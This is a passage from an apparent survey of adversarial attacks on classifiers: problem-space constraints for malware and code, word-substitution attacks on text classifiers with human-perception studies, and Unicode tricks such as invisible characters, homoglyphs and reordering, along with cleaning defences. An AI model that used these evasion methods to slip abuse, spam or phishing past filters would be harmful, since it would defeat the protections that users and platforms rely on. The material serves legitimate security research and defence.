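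The real program's vector differs from the one the attacker wanted by the side-effect features, written η. In the example, η = (0, 0, 1, 1) and the real vector is *x* + δ* + η. Pierazzi and colleagues compare this to projection in numerical optimisation. The attacker finds the best point in a large region, but no real object lies there, so the attacker has to move to a point in a smaller region that real objects can reach. That smaller region may consist of disconnected parts.

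Side effects depend on the object being modified. If the attacker's program already reads stored files, its vector is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the same calendar component adds only one unwanted feature, the internet connection. Adding the component's vector to the program's would count file access twice and give a 2, which is not a valid value for a yes-or-no feature. *DroidBreaker* (2026) corrects for this in its calculations.

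Side effects do not follow the gradient, so they can move the score in the attacker's favor or against it. In the example they could only hurt the attacker, because δ* already gave the lowest score that Ω allows. If an attacker instead stops at the first vector that barely crosses the boundary, side effects might push the real object further across it or back to the original side.

### Four constraints on the real object

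Pierazzi and colleagues describe attacks on real objects in terms of edits to those objects. A transformation turns one object into another, and **T** is a sequence of transformations that turns object *z* into the altered object **T**(*z*). The altered object must satisfy four constraints, together called the problem-space constraints Γ. In the table, *S*τ(*z*) is the result of running test τ on object *z*.

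| Constraint | What it asks | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Can the attacker make these edits? | $\mathbf{T} \in \mathcal{T}$ |
| Preserved semantics | Does the object still do or mean the same? | $S_\tau(z) = S_\tau(\mathbf{T}(z))$ for every test τ in Υ |
| Plausibility | Does a person take it for genuine? | $\pi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = 1$ for every test π in Π |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Does it survive automatic cleaning? | $A(\mathbf{T}(z)) = \mathbf{T}(z)$ for every cleaning step *A* in Λ |

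The available transformations depend on the domain and on the attacker. In images, for example, pixel values must remain whole numbers from 0 to 255. An attacker who has a finished program but not its source code may be able to add parts to it but not safely remove any. The table does not list validity separately because a transformation, by definition, turns one object in the problem space into another, so an edit that produces a file no computer can run does not count as one.

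Ideally, preserved semantics would mean that the two objects behave identically in every situation. For programs, this is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine it correctly for every pair. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define equivalence relative to a set of tests, Υ. Two versions of a sorting function may both pass a test on the list (3, 1, 2), while one mishandles lists with repeated numbers. If Υ contains no such list, the two versions count as equivalent. The alternative is to use only transformations designed to preserve behaviour, though Quiring warns that even careful replacements can differ in odd cases, such as when the computer runs out of memory.

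People usually have to judge whether an altered object is plausible. Pierazzi and colleagues mention user studies in which experts do this, and note that automatic checks are often hard to devise. Quiring and colleagues wrote that plausibility in code corresponds to imperceptibility in images. Both are meant to keep people from becoming suspicious, but a program can be plausible even after someone has visibly rewritten half of it.

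Any of these sets of tests can be empty, in which case every object passes. This lets the framework cover the attacks Gilmer and colleagues described in which no person inspects the input, such as a thief unlocking a stolen phone. Leaving Π empty is reasonable for those attacks, but less so when the researchers did not consider plausibility. The formula does not distinguish the two cases.

Quiring's thesis adds a fifth constraint, that an attack should not depend on a semantic gap. A semantic gap is a difference between what the classifier reads and what the program that uses the object reads. For example, a compiler ignores comments in source code, so an attacker can put any words there without affecting what the code does. If the classifier counts those words, the attacker can change the features with hardly any side effects. Quiring treats this constraint and robustness to preprocessing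 as optional. Attacks that violate them expose real weaknesses, but a defender can often repair those weaknesses without changing the model, in this case by deleting the comments before classification.

### What it means to survive cleaning

Many systems process an object before classifying it. They compress images, filter noise out of recordings or delete unused code from programs. Pierazzi and colleagues' formula requires that none of these steps change the altered object at all.

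An attacker can often meet the requirement by carrying out the defender's cleaning step first. This works when the step leaves an already clean object unchanged, as a tool that deletes unused code does with a program that has none. Quiring makes this point about macros, which are abbreviations in source code that the compiler writes out in full. If the defender's system also writes them out, the attacker can do so before making any other change.

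The formula does not suit lossy compression. An MP3 encoder discards part of the sound, so what comes out differs from what went in, and this is true of ordinary recordings as well. Taken literally, the formula would reject practically every recording. Pierazzi and colleagues nevertheless list Carlini and Wagner's audio attack as robust to MP3 compression. The recording changes in that case, but the speech recogniser still makes the error that the attacker wanted. A formula for this would be

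$$f_t(\varphi(A(\mathbf{T}(z)))) < 0 \quad \text{for every } A \in \Lambda$$

Requiring an altered object to fool the classifier after cleaning is weaker than requiring cleaning to leave the object unchanged. An object that fools the classifier and is unchanged by cleaning meets both requirements, but an object that cleaning changes may still fool the classifier. Quiring states the constraint in roughly the weaker way, that the attack should not fail if the preprocessing changes. The weaker version is better for judging whether a system is safe, because a compressed recording that still causes the error does as much harm as an uncompressed one, and the strict version would not count it.

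The extended version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, by Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), replaces the term "robustness to preprocessing" with "absent artifacts". The original paper already used "artifacts" for traces that simple tools can detect without machine learning, and the new name emphasizes those traces instead of the tools.

### The complete problem

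With all the constraints in place, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\mathbf{T} \in \mathcal{T}} \; f_t(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))) = f_t(x + \delta^* + \eta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma$$

Here the attacker searches for a series of edits, rather than for a vector as in the feature-space attack. The attacker computes the score from the edited object, so the score already reflects the edits' side effects.

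The formula does not limit the size of the change. Γ can include such a limit, but that requires defining the size of a change to an object. Quiring suggests counting the transformations, or measuring the edit distance between two texts, which is the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Neither is an L*p* norm on the features. In the C program, a single edit can change 17 features.

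The attacker also needs a way to search for edits, and Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two. One starts by editing the object and checking how the score changes. This needs no knowledge of the model's internals, and it accounts for side effects automatically because every score comes from a real object. The other starts with the gradient and looks for edits that match it, which can use more information about the model but requires estimating how each edit will change the features.

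### Images, text and code compared

Pierazzi and colleagues used the framework to describe eleven attacks, ten by other researchers and one of their own. The table gives their entries for Carlini and Wagner's image attack, Li and colleagues' attack on text classifiers (TextBugger), and Quiring and colleagues' attack on authorship classifiers.

| | Images | Text | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | Differentiable, not invertible | Differentiable, not invertible | Neither |
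| Available transformations | Changes to pixels, in whole numbers from 0 to 255 | Changes to characters and words | A fixed set of code transformations that leave the layout alone |
| Preserved semantics | Norm bound | Similar-looking characters, words with similar meanings | Each transformation preserves behaviour |
| Plausibility | Norm bound | Small edit distance, user study | Survey of developers |
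| Robustness to preprocessing | Not considered | Not considered | Survives changes to the layout |
| Side-effect features | None | None | Close to none |

The same norm bound appears twice in the image column because it is used both to keep the picture in its category and to keep people from noticing the change. The text and code columns list different methods for these two purposes, and either purpose can fail while the other is met. For example, a replaced word can read naturally but reverse the meaning of a sentence, and an awkwardly rewritten program can still work perfectly.

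Images lose some of this advantage in the physical world. Pierazzi and colleagues also describe an attack on face recognition that uses printed spectacle frames. A printer has to be able to produce the colours, the pattern has to work when the wearer turns their head, and the frames should look like something a person might wear. The attack was still sensitive to lighting and camera distance.

Some entries in the plausibility row do not measure plausibility. For an attack on PDF files, the row records that a reader program can still open the file. This tests validity, since a file can open and still contain something no person would take for a genuine document. For one of the attacks on Windows programs, the row records that plausibility was not explicitly considered.

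The bottom row is also open to question. It lists no side effects for text, although Quiring later gave having to rewrite a sentence to fit a new word as an example of side effects. Both can be right, because TextBugger swaps single characters and words, which often leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. The table describes particular attacks, not everything an attacker could do in a domain.

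The "close to none" for source code is harder to reconcile with the 17 features that changed when one declaration moved. The explanation may be that η measures how far the real vector ends up from the one the attacker was aiming at. Quiring and colleagues tried transformations and watched the score instead of aiming at a particular vector, so they had no planned δ* from which the result could deviate. On this reading, a low η reflects how the attacker searched and does not show that edits to source code change few features.

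### When a feature-space attack is necessary

Attacks on vectors are much cheaper to run than attacks on objects, so it would help to know what one implies about the other. Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about this. According to the first, a real object can fool the classifier only if a feature-space attack exists under Ω:

$$\exists\, \mathbf{T}:\; \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma,\; f_t(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))) < 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \exists\, \delta \models \Omega:\; f_t(x + \delta) < 0$$

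Suppose that some series of edits to an object succeeds as an attack. Let *x* be the original object's vector, and let δ be the altered object's vector minus *x*. Adding δ to *x* gives the altered object's vector, so δ is a successful feature-space attack. An attacker, or someone testing a model, can therefore look for a feature-space attack first and give up on the object if there is none.

One step assumes that this δ satisfies Ω. Pierazzi and colleagues support this assumption by stating that Γ determines Ω and is at least as strict, so Ω admits whatever a permitted object can produce. The theorem holds if Ω is derived from the real objects in this way. But they also name the norm bound as a typical Ω, and researchers often choose a norm bound without checking what real objects can do.

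Suppose the scanner checks a program that sends messages, reads files and connects to the internet, but has no calendar. Its vector is (1, 0, 1, 1) and its score is 4.5. If Ω is an L0 limit of one changed feature, no feature-space attack exists, because adding a calendar lowers the score only to 1.5 and no other single change lowers it further. But suppose the attacker can also rewrite the program to hand its messages to another app, which removes the first feature without changing what the user gets. With this edit and the calendar, the vector becomes (0, 1, 1, 1) and the score falls to −0.5. The real attack succeeds even though there is no feature-space attack, because it changes two features and Ω allows only one.

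The same limit is too loose for the attacker's first program, (1, 0, 0, 0). It allows adding the calendar feature alone, which would bring the score to −1, but no available component adds only that feature. So a single norm bound can exclude attacks that are possible and allow others that are not.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a study of intrusion detection in industrial networks, credits the framework with explaining why success rates in feature space systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve with real objects. That is right when Ω allows everything real objects can do and a good deal more, but it does not hold for every Ω. In their own experiment with Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues found that measuring an attacker's effort by the size of the feature change made a hardened detector look more robust than it was.

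### When it is enough

The second theorem gives a condition under which a feature-space attack guarantees a real one. The attacker must be able to realise every perturbation that Ω allows, exactly and without side effects:

$$\forall\, \delta \models \Omega \;\; \exists\, \mathbf{T}:\; \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma,\; \varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta$$

If this holds and some δ fools the classifier, then some permitted object has the vector *x* + δ and fools it too.

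Digital images come close to meeting the condition, since an attacker can set each pixel independently. Strictly speaking, Ω must also restrict pixel values to whole numbers, or it would allow a change of 3.4, which no image file can record. Images also meet the condition only if robustness to preprocessing is not required in its strict form. If every altered image had to survive lossy compression unchanged, most perturbations would fail, even those far too faint to see.

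The condition is false for the scanner because Ω allows adding the calendar alone. It is also false for Quiring's C program if Ω allows changing the one feature the attacker cared about without changing the other 16. The same will be true of most software and much text, wherever one feature cannot change without others changing too.

An attack may still be possible. The attacker cannot add only the calendar component to the first program, but can add it and also hand its messages to another app. The result is again (0, 1, 1, 1), with a score of −0.5. A real attack needs only one successful perturbation that the attacker can realise, whereas the theorem's condition requires every successful perturbation to be realisable. Pierazzi and colleagues explain that they chose the stronger condition because an attacker may not know which edits lead to a particular vector. The theorem is therefore partly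 about what the attacker knows, as well as which objects exist.

In their proof, they restate the condition as the ability to change any single feature by any amount while leaving the rest alone, which is more than the theorem needs. In the loan record, for instance, nobody can lower the total debt alone and keep the figures consistent. But if Ω already contains the rule that the debts add up, Ω excludes that change. Every perturbation it does allow might still correspond to a possible record, and then the condition holds even though no debt can change on its own. In domains whose rules people can write down, a carefully stated Ω can bring the two spaces much closer together.

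A corollary covers cases where the condition holds for only some features. The attacker can then search only those features, and every vector they find will correspond to a real object. For example, a customer can choose to pay exactly 101 euros instead of 100, but cannot choose the age of their account. If the search finds nothing, the model may still be vulnerable through the remaining features, where changes are possible but have side effects.

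## Changing words without changing what readers understand

Replacing even one word in a film review makes a change that anyone can see by comparing the two versions. An attack that replaces words therefore cannot be imperceptible in the way a faint change to a photograph is. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, noted that researchers on text still use the term "imperceptible" but have not agreed on what it means.

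In practice, researchers have used two requirements for altered text. The first is that it should look almost the same as the original, as it does after a small misspelling or when a letter is swapped for a character that looks the same but has a different code. The second is that it should mean the same, even if it looks different. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a shift from the first requirement to the second. Early attacks limited the number of edits, while later ones try to measure how much the meaning has changed.

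Meaning matters because it normally determines the correct label, which an adversarial example must preserve. An early survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), required that alterations not change the "should-be" output, and found that few of the attacks it covered considered this.

### Four constraints and their automatic checks

Morris and colleagues sorted the requirements on altered text into four constraints and broke each of them in turn with the same line of Shakespeare:

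| Constraint | A change to "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it | Usual automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | "summer's" becomes "winter's" | Similarity of word or sentence embeddings |
| Grammaticality | "compare" becomes "compares" | Grammar checker |
| Overlap | Stray letters, digits and symbols garble several words | Edit distance |
| Non-suspicion | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" | A classifier trained to tell real text from altered text |

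Few attacks need to meet all four constraints. For example, a student trying to get a plagiarised essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but someone distributing a pirated PDF can leave visible changes in it.

Changing words without changing the meaning of a text usually preserves its correct label, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. In practice, word changes more often alter the meaning but not the label. For example, replacing "funny" with "moving" in a positive film review changes what the review claims about the film, but the review is still positive.

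Edit distance and grammar are fairly easy to check by computer. Meaning is harder, and most attacks estimate it with a second model. A sentence encoder turns a whole sentence into a vector, and the attack compares the vectors of the original and altered sentences by the angle θ between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Attacks also use it to compare single words, often with "counter-fitted" embeddings, which researchers have adjusted to push synonyms together and antonyms apart.

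Morris and colleagues point out that if both vectors have length 1, then

$$\|u - v\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

so a minimum similarity of 0.9 is exactly the same rule as a maximum L2 distance of about 0.45. The norm bound has come back, applied to embeddings instead of pixels. Whether it works depends on how well distances between embeddings match differences in meaning.

### When the similarity model makes the mistake

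An attack of this kind counts an altered text *x*′ as a success when the classifier's answer changes and the similarity model *S* gives a high enough score:

$$f(x') \ne f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad S(x, x') \ge \epsilon$$

But *S* is also a neural network and can be wrong. Morris gives an example from entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes two bearded men sitting side by side, and the second, "Two men are sitting down," is changed to "Two women are standing down." The entailment model correctly classifies the changed sentence as contradicting the first. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a popular choice for *S*, gives the original and changed versions of the second sentence a similarity of 0.93. That is high enough for a typical attack to record the entailment model's correct answer as an error.

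Morris calls this a second-order adversarial example, because the text has fooled the similarity model instead of the classifier. To measure how common these are, Morris ran an attack that replaced three words with antonyms and looked for altered sentences that the similarity model still accepted. For comparison, an ordinary attack used synonyms against nine classifiers. Synonym swaps that fooled a classifier were over twice as common as antonym swaps that fooled the similarity model. This is only partly reassuring, because the comparison assumes that the synonyms kept the meaning.

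The Universal Sentence Encoder separated the two kinds better than BERTScore, another similarity measure, for all nine classifiers, by margins of 0.001 to 0.146 on a scale from 0 to 1. BERTScore had done better in earlier comparisons with human ratings of translations, so a measure's success at one language task does not guarantee that it will work well in an attack. Morris also noticed that replacing one word affects the score less as the text gets longer. A fixed threshold that detects a reversed meaning in a short sentence may therefore fail to detect one in a long review.

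### What people thought of two attacks

Morris and colleagues asked people to check two well-known attacks. GeneticAttack, by Alzantot and colleagues, tries many combinations of synonyms and keeps the most promising. TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019, finds the words that most affect the classifier's output and replaces them. Both groups claimed that their attacks preserved meaning and grammar without arousing suspicion, and both reported high success rates.

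Some of TextFooler's substitutions appeared to change the meaning of the text. In one film review, it replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike". In another, it changed "great character interaction" to "gargantuan character interaction". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative both times, though the new prediction was arguably correct for the first review.

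The human judges saw each original next to its altered version and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues chose this wording because people tend to call two passages "similar" when most of the words match, even if their meanings are opposite. They proposed that an attack should average at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

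LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found that 38% of the altered texts contained more errors than the originals. The figure was 50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack. Many of the new errors were ones that people rarely make. In 3,115 texts, the number of times "a" or "an" came before a plural rose from 20 to 294.

To test non-suspicion, human judges were shown a mixture of real reviews and TextFooler's altered versions and asked to tell them apart. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They accepted 43% of the altered reviews as real, so TextFooler often produced plausible text. But when they called a review computer-altered, they were right three times out of four.

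Morris and colleagues then looked for settings that matched human judgement. They asked people which pairs of words were interchangeable and, based on the answers, raised the minimum similarity between words from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. After a similar test with whole passages, they set the minimum similarity between sentences at 0.98. They also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The attack otherwise searched for words as before.

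| Reviews | Meaning preserved, original settings | Meaning preserved, stricter settings | Attack success, original settings | Attack success, stricter settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Success also fell from about 95% to below 15% on two entailment datasets. Most of the drop came from the limit on word similarity. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, success rose to between 53% and 87%, while removing only the grammar check added less than two percentage points. The original success rates thus depended mainly on substitutes that people would not accept as synonyms.

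Some of the surviving examples show real errors. One reviewer advised readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" made the classifier call this a positive review, although no reader would. The low success rates don't prove that such errors are rare, because a similarity limit strict enough to remove most bad substitutes will also remove some good ones, and the attack tried only synonyms. Morris and colleagues left open how well the classifiers would handle whole-sentence paraphrases that kept the meaning.

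Loose limits also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because it accepted worse synonyms, not because its search method was better. With identical limits, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better than TextFooler's, succeeding 95.0% of the time against 91.1% under the loose settings and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, but it needed at least 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

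### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Most attack papers that asked people about the altered text had fewer than ten participants, and the TextFooler paper had two. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) recruited 378 for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They ran nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers for the same three sets of reviews. Each participant first saw five altered and five original reviews, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same review. They labeled each review positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

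Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the originals. They thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the originals. The attacks differed widely:

| Text | Correct label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
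| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

For the first four attacks, the share of correct labels did not differ significantly from the originals. For BAE and CLARE, it was little better than chance. Both choose replacements with a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the words around it. This may explain the result, since "great" and "dreadful" fit equally well into "The film was ___", and a replacement that looks natural can still reverse the review. Readers found text from BAE and CLARE less suspicious than text from most of the other attacks. Kuleshov and TextFooler usually kept the label but produced text that readers distrusted.

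FGA, a faster version of GeneticAttack, did well on both measures, but the comparison favours it. FGA and IGA change at most 20% of the words in a text, while the study included texts from the other attacks with up to 40% changed. People were more suspicious of texts with more altered words.

TextFooler's 85.9% is consistent with the poor ratings that its texts received from the judges in the study by Morris and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. What Dyrmishi and colleagues call "validity" is label preservation, and a review can lose much of its meaning and remain recognisably positive. When their participants compared the two versions, they gave TextFooler only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the meaning. Preserving the label is enough for someone testing a sentiment classifier, because the label shows whether the classifier's new answer is wrong, but an attacker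 with a particular message also needs to preserve the rest of the meaning.

Participants found about half of the replaced words when they knew how many there were. Among the altered texts, they thought a computer had changed 86.8% of those whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear.

The findings on grammar are harder to interpret. Participants reported new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, but LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%, so it is a poor substitute for human judges. Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that texts with errors aroused less suspicion than texts without, and that people saw fewer errors in more heavily altered texts. These surprising results may come from how the researchers coded the answers. They asked whether a text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If they counted "yes" as reporting an error,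 both results reverse and match what one would expect. This would also explain why CLARE's texts apparently had the most errors when people saw them alone, but the fewest new errors when people could compare them with the originals.

Dyrmishi and colleagues note that their study covered only English reviews of at most 50 words and attacks that replaced words. They also chose texts evenly across different amounts of alteration, so the averages do not show what an attack would typically produce. Participants mislabelled 28% of the altered reviews, but they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so not all of those errors can be attributed to the attacks.

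The questionnaire is another limitation. It first explained that a program can alter text by replacing words, then asked participants to look for such texts. Someone reading reviews to choose a restaurant may overlook a clumsy phrase.

### How suspicious is suspicious?

How researchers ask about suspicion strongly affects the answer. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale from 1 ("very confident" that a person wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They collected 3,715 ratings of film reviews and versions altered by four attacks. Participants knew that a program had changed some of the texts.

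Original reviews averaged 2.05 and altered ones 2.42, which is still on the human side of the scale. Participants gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered reviews and 17% of the originals, a much smaller difference than Dyrmishi and colleagues found. For reviews altered by TextFooler, the share was 21%, only slightly higher than for the originals.

Tonni and colleagues also suggest comparing the studies by treating every score above 1 as suspicion. By that rule, people suspected 71% of the altered reviews, which is closer to the earlier study's 60%. But they also suspected 61% of the originals, compared with 21% in the earlier study, so the results do not really match. The three people who rated each text also disagreed with one another, and all gave the same score to only 43 of the 315 texts.

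Participants' expectations mattered less. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told participants that altered texts outnumbered originals. The average score rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but the order of the four attacks stayed the same. BAE's texts remained the most suspicious, followed by those from an attack that introduces typing errors. Dyrmishi and colleagues had found BAE less suspicious than TextFooler, and Tonni and colleagues could not explain why their results differed.

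They then tested whether automatic measures of similarity could predict suspicion. Eleven measures had almost no correlation with the human ratings (−0.14 to 0.02). This is partly expected, because the measures compare a text with its original, which the participants never saw. The attacks also produce only texts similar to the original, with average BERTScores of about 0.98, so the scores vary little and any correlation is harder to detect.

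A language model can act as the judge instead. Tonni and colleagues gave a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 three sample ratings with explanations and asked it to use the same scale. Its scores separated altered texts from originals better than they matched people's suspicions. A model that detects alterations well may not be a good substitute for a human reader, who may miss some of the changes it detects. Newer models may do better at either task.

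GPT-4's scores were still useful as one input to a predictor that also used the text and several hundred other measurements. The predictor's output had a correlation of 0.515 with human ratings. Tonni and colleagues added the predictor to TextFooler as an extra constraint and tested it on 23 reviews for which TextFooler's ordinary output looked especially suspicious. In 18 of the 23 pairs, people thought the new version was more likely than the ordinary one to be written by a human. The average suspicion score fell from 2.61 to 2.26, about as much as the overall difference between altered and original reviews. The sample is small, but the result shows that an attack can aim for plausibility directly, without relying on similarity to an original.

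### Attackers who only need to get a message across

Someone who wants to post an insult has no need to avoid suspicion. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that such a person wants to get the insult past the filter and have readers understand it. Readers may notice the strange spelling but still understand the message. The attacker also sees only whether the filter accepts a post, has no training in machine learning and will not send hundreds of test messages.

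Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the filter, keeping the harmful meaning and using few attempts above small changes, fluency and correct grammar as aims of an attack. They apply this ranking only to security. For other uses, such as adding altered texts to a training set, they agree that changes should be small and the text of good quality.

They tested the idea on ten datasets that cover abusive comments, spam, fake reviews, unreliable news and leaks of sensitive information. Alongside published attacks they ran ROCKET, their own set of simple rules, which imitates the misspellings and irrelevant padding that they found in real posts on Chinese social media. The filter in every case was a version of BERT, a widely used language model. Three people scored each sampled text from 0 to 2 for how much of the harmful meaning survived. The results for abusive comments are the most striking:

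| Attack | What it changes | Success on tweets | Success on Wikipedia comments | Abusive meaning kept (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Words | 56.8% | 40.4% | 0.35 |
| SememePSO | Words | 66.9% | 51.9% | 0.69 |
| TextFooler | Words | 10.4% | 12.5% | 0.87 |
| DeepWordBug, milder setting | Spelling | 56.4% | 35.9% | 1.45 |
| ROCKET | Spelling and padding | 72.4% | 64.2% | 1.98 |

BERT-Attack got about half of the comments past the filter, but most of those no longer contained much abuse, so letting them through may have been correct. ROCKET kept almost all of the abuse but did not hide its changes. On tweets averaging 14 words, its edit distance exceeded 1,000 characters. The padded comments still scored higher than the originals on an automatic measure of fluency.

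On spam, no attack succeeded more than 6.5% of the time. BERT-Attack succeeded more often than ROCKET on several other datasets. However, people rated how well the attacks preserved meaning only for the fake reviews and abusive comments, and BERT-Attack scored 0.45 out of 2 on the reviews.

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that adversarial text is not a real threat if people misunderstand it or suspect a computer wrote it. The two papers agree that people must understand the text as intended. Hate speech that nobody perceives as hateful has failed, even if it gets past the filter. The papers disagree about whether the text must also avoid suspicion, and each is right about different tasks.

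For abuse, Chen and colleagues have the better argument, because the target of an insult doesn't have to believe that the text is ordinary. Neither does a willing recipient of confidential information sent past a company's filter, like the viewers of the pirated boxing match. Suspicion would matter only if someone else read the message before it arrived.

Dyrmishi and colleagues are right, however, about fake reviews and phishing emails. A shopper who thinks a program wrote a review will ignore it. Tonni and colleagues add that security courses teach people to look for errors in emails, so a misspelling that gets a phishing message past the filter may alert the recipient. Raters scored ROCKET's fake reviews 1.78 out of 2 for keeping the deceptive content, but they did not judge whether a shopper would believe the reviews.

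Spam and fake news lie between these cases. An advertisement for pills can work despite odd spelling, but Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news are more effective when they read naturally. Fake news depends more on being believed than spam does. Dyrmishi and colleagues reproduce an altered news item in which crude inventions replace well-known names. The changes fooled a detector, but no reader would take the item seriously.

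Someone writing a fake review or a phishing email can usually start from scratch, so the text doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an original. It only has to be plausible and achieve its purpose. Attacks that generate text with a language model, instead of swapping words, could use this freedom. *Q-FAKER* (2025) generates text in this way and tests it on four of the five kinds of task that Chen and colleagues collected. However, it still judges quality partly by similarity to an original sentence, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, along with fluency and the increase in grammatical errors. A new phishing email that shared little with the original would score badly for similarity, even if every recipient believed it.

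## Text that looks the same but is encoded differently

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers, one for each character, and a font turns the numbers into shapes on a screen. People read the shapes, while a language model processes the numbers. Different sequences can produce the same shapes, so an attacker can change what the model receives without changing any pixel a person sees. Unlike a change of wording, this kind of change can literally meet the standard of imperceptibility used for images.

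Scammers used lookalike text long before researchers tested it on language models. In July 2000, a fake version of paypal.com had a capital "I" in place of the final lower-case "l" in "paypal", which looks almost identical in many fonts. In late 2018, a security company found phishing emails that got past Microsoft's filters because the malicious links contained zero-width characters. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes that case and tests such characters against commercial text classifiers.

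### Four kinds of hidden change

Most software encodes text in Unicode, a standard that has to serve every writing system. It therefore contains letters from different alphabets that look alike, characters that take up no space, and commands that switch the direction of writing. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, sorted the resulting attacks into four kinds:

| Kind | What a person sees | What the model receives |
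|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | The original text | Extra characters, which can break a word into unfamiliar pieces |
| Look-alike letters (homoglyphs) | The original text, or very nearly | A letter from another alphabet, which makes the word rare or unknown |
| Reordering | The original text | The same characters in a different order, plus the commands that rearrange them on screen |
| Deletions | The original text | Extra characters, plus the commands that erase them on screen |

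*Bad Characters: Imperceptible NLP Attacks* includes an example in which the English text on the screen contains an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the French translation names account 4321. The file stores the digits as 4321, and a direction command displays them in reverse. The paper's title also contains 1,000 invisible characters.

Boucher and colleagues tested eight models, three of them commercial, on translation, the detection of abusive comments and three other language tasks. Their search method used only the models' outputs. It started with random changes, kept the most damaging ones and recombined them. They allowed up to five changes per text, with one invisible character or one swapped letter, for example, counting as one change.

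Every model was vulnerable to at least some of the four kinds of attack. The toxicity score of one insult fell from 96.8% to 8.2%, and the attacks reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. In an entailment task, Boucher and colleagues tried to make the model give each of the three possible answers in turn, and succeeded up to 80% of the time. About a third of these attempts would succeed without any change, because one of the three answers is correct. With ten changes, the hidden attacks worked about as well as five earlier methods that left visible traces.

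Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, including IBM's. Boucher and colleagues thought the software that splits text into pieces for these models probably discarded the characters before they reached the models.

Their limit of five changes does not measure visibility, because 250 invisible characters are no easier to see than one, whereas a perturbation to a photograph becomes visible if it is made large enough. When they added 250 invisible characters to a Google search for "The meaning of life", the number of results dropped from about 990 million to zero. In a later study, *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used unusual encodings to control the results of particular searches on Google and Bing.

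Whether a character is invisible depends on the program that displays it. Boucher and colleagues used one common font and the Unicode Consortium's lists of look-alikes, not readers' judgements, to judge what looks the same. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters by displaying them in a terminal, a text document and a data file. It found that 130 of the characters left no visible trace, though some of these may show up in other programs.

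### What cleaning removes, and what it costs

These attacks easily satisfy most of the constraints on a real altered object. Anyone who can submit text can make the changes, the meaning stays exactly the same, and the text looks as genuine as before. Whether an attack works depends on its robustness to preprocessing, because a system that cleans its input can remove the changes before the text reaches the model.

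The most general way to clean text is to display it as an image and have optical character recognition (OCR) software read it back, so that the model receives roughly what a person would see. Boucher and colleagues tested this on the altered sentences they had used against a translation model, 500 of each kind. OCR stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most of those that used look-alike letters. It also misread some ordinary text, which lowered the model's normal translation score by 6.2%.

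Methods that need less computation deal with one kind of change at a time. Without retraining the model, a system can delete invisible characters, replace unusual letters with common look-alikes, put characters in the order in which they appear on screen, and carry out any deletions encoded in the text. Boucher and colleagues considered look-alikes the hardest to handle, because someone has to decide which letters are equivalent across the enormous Unicode standard.

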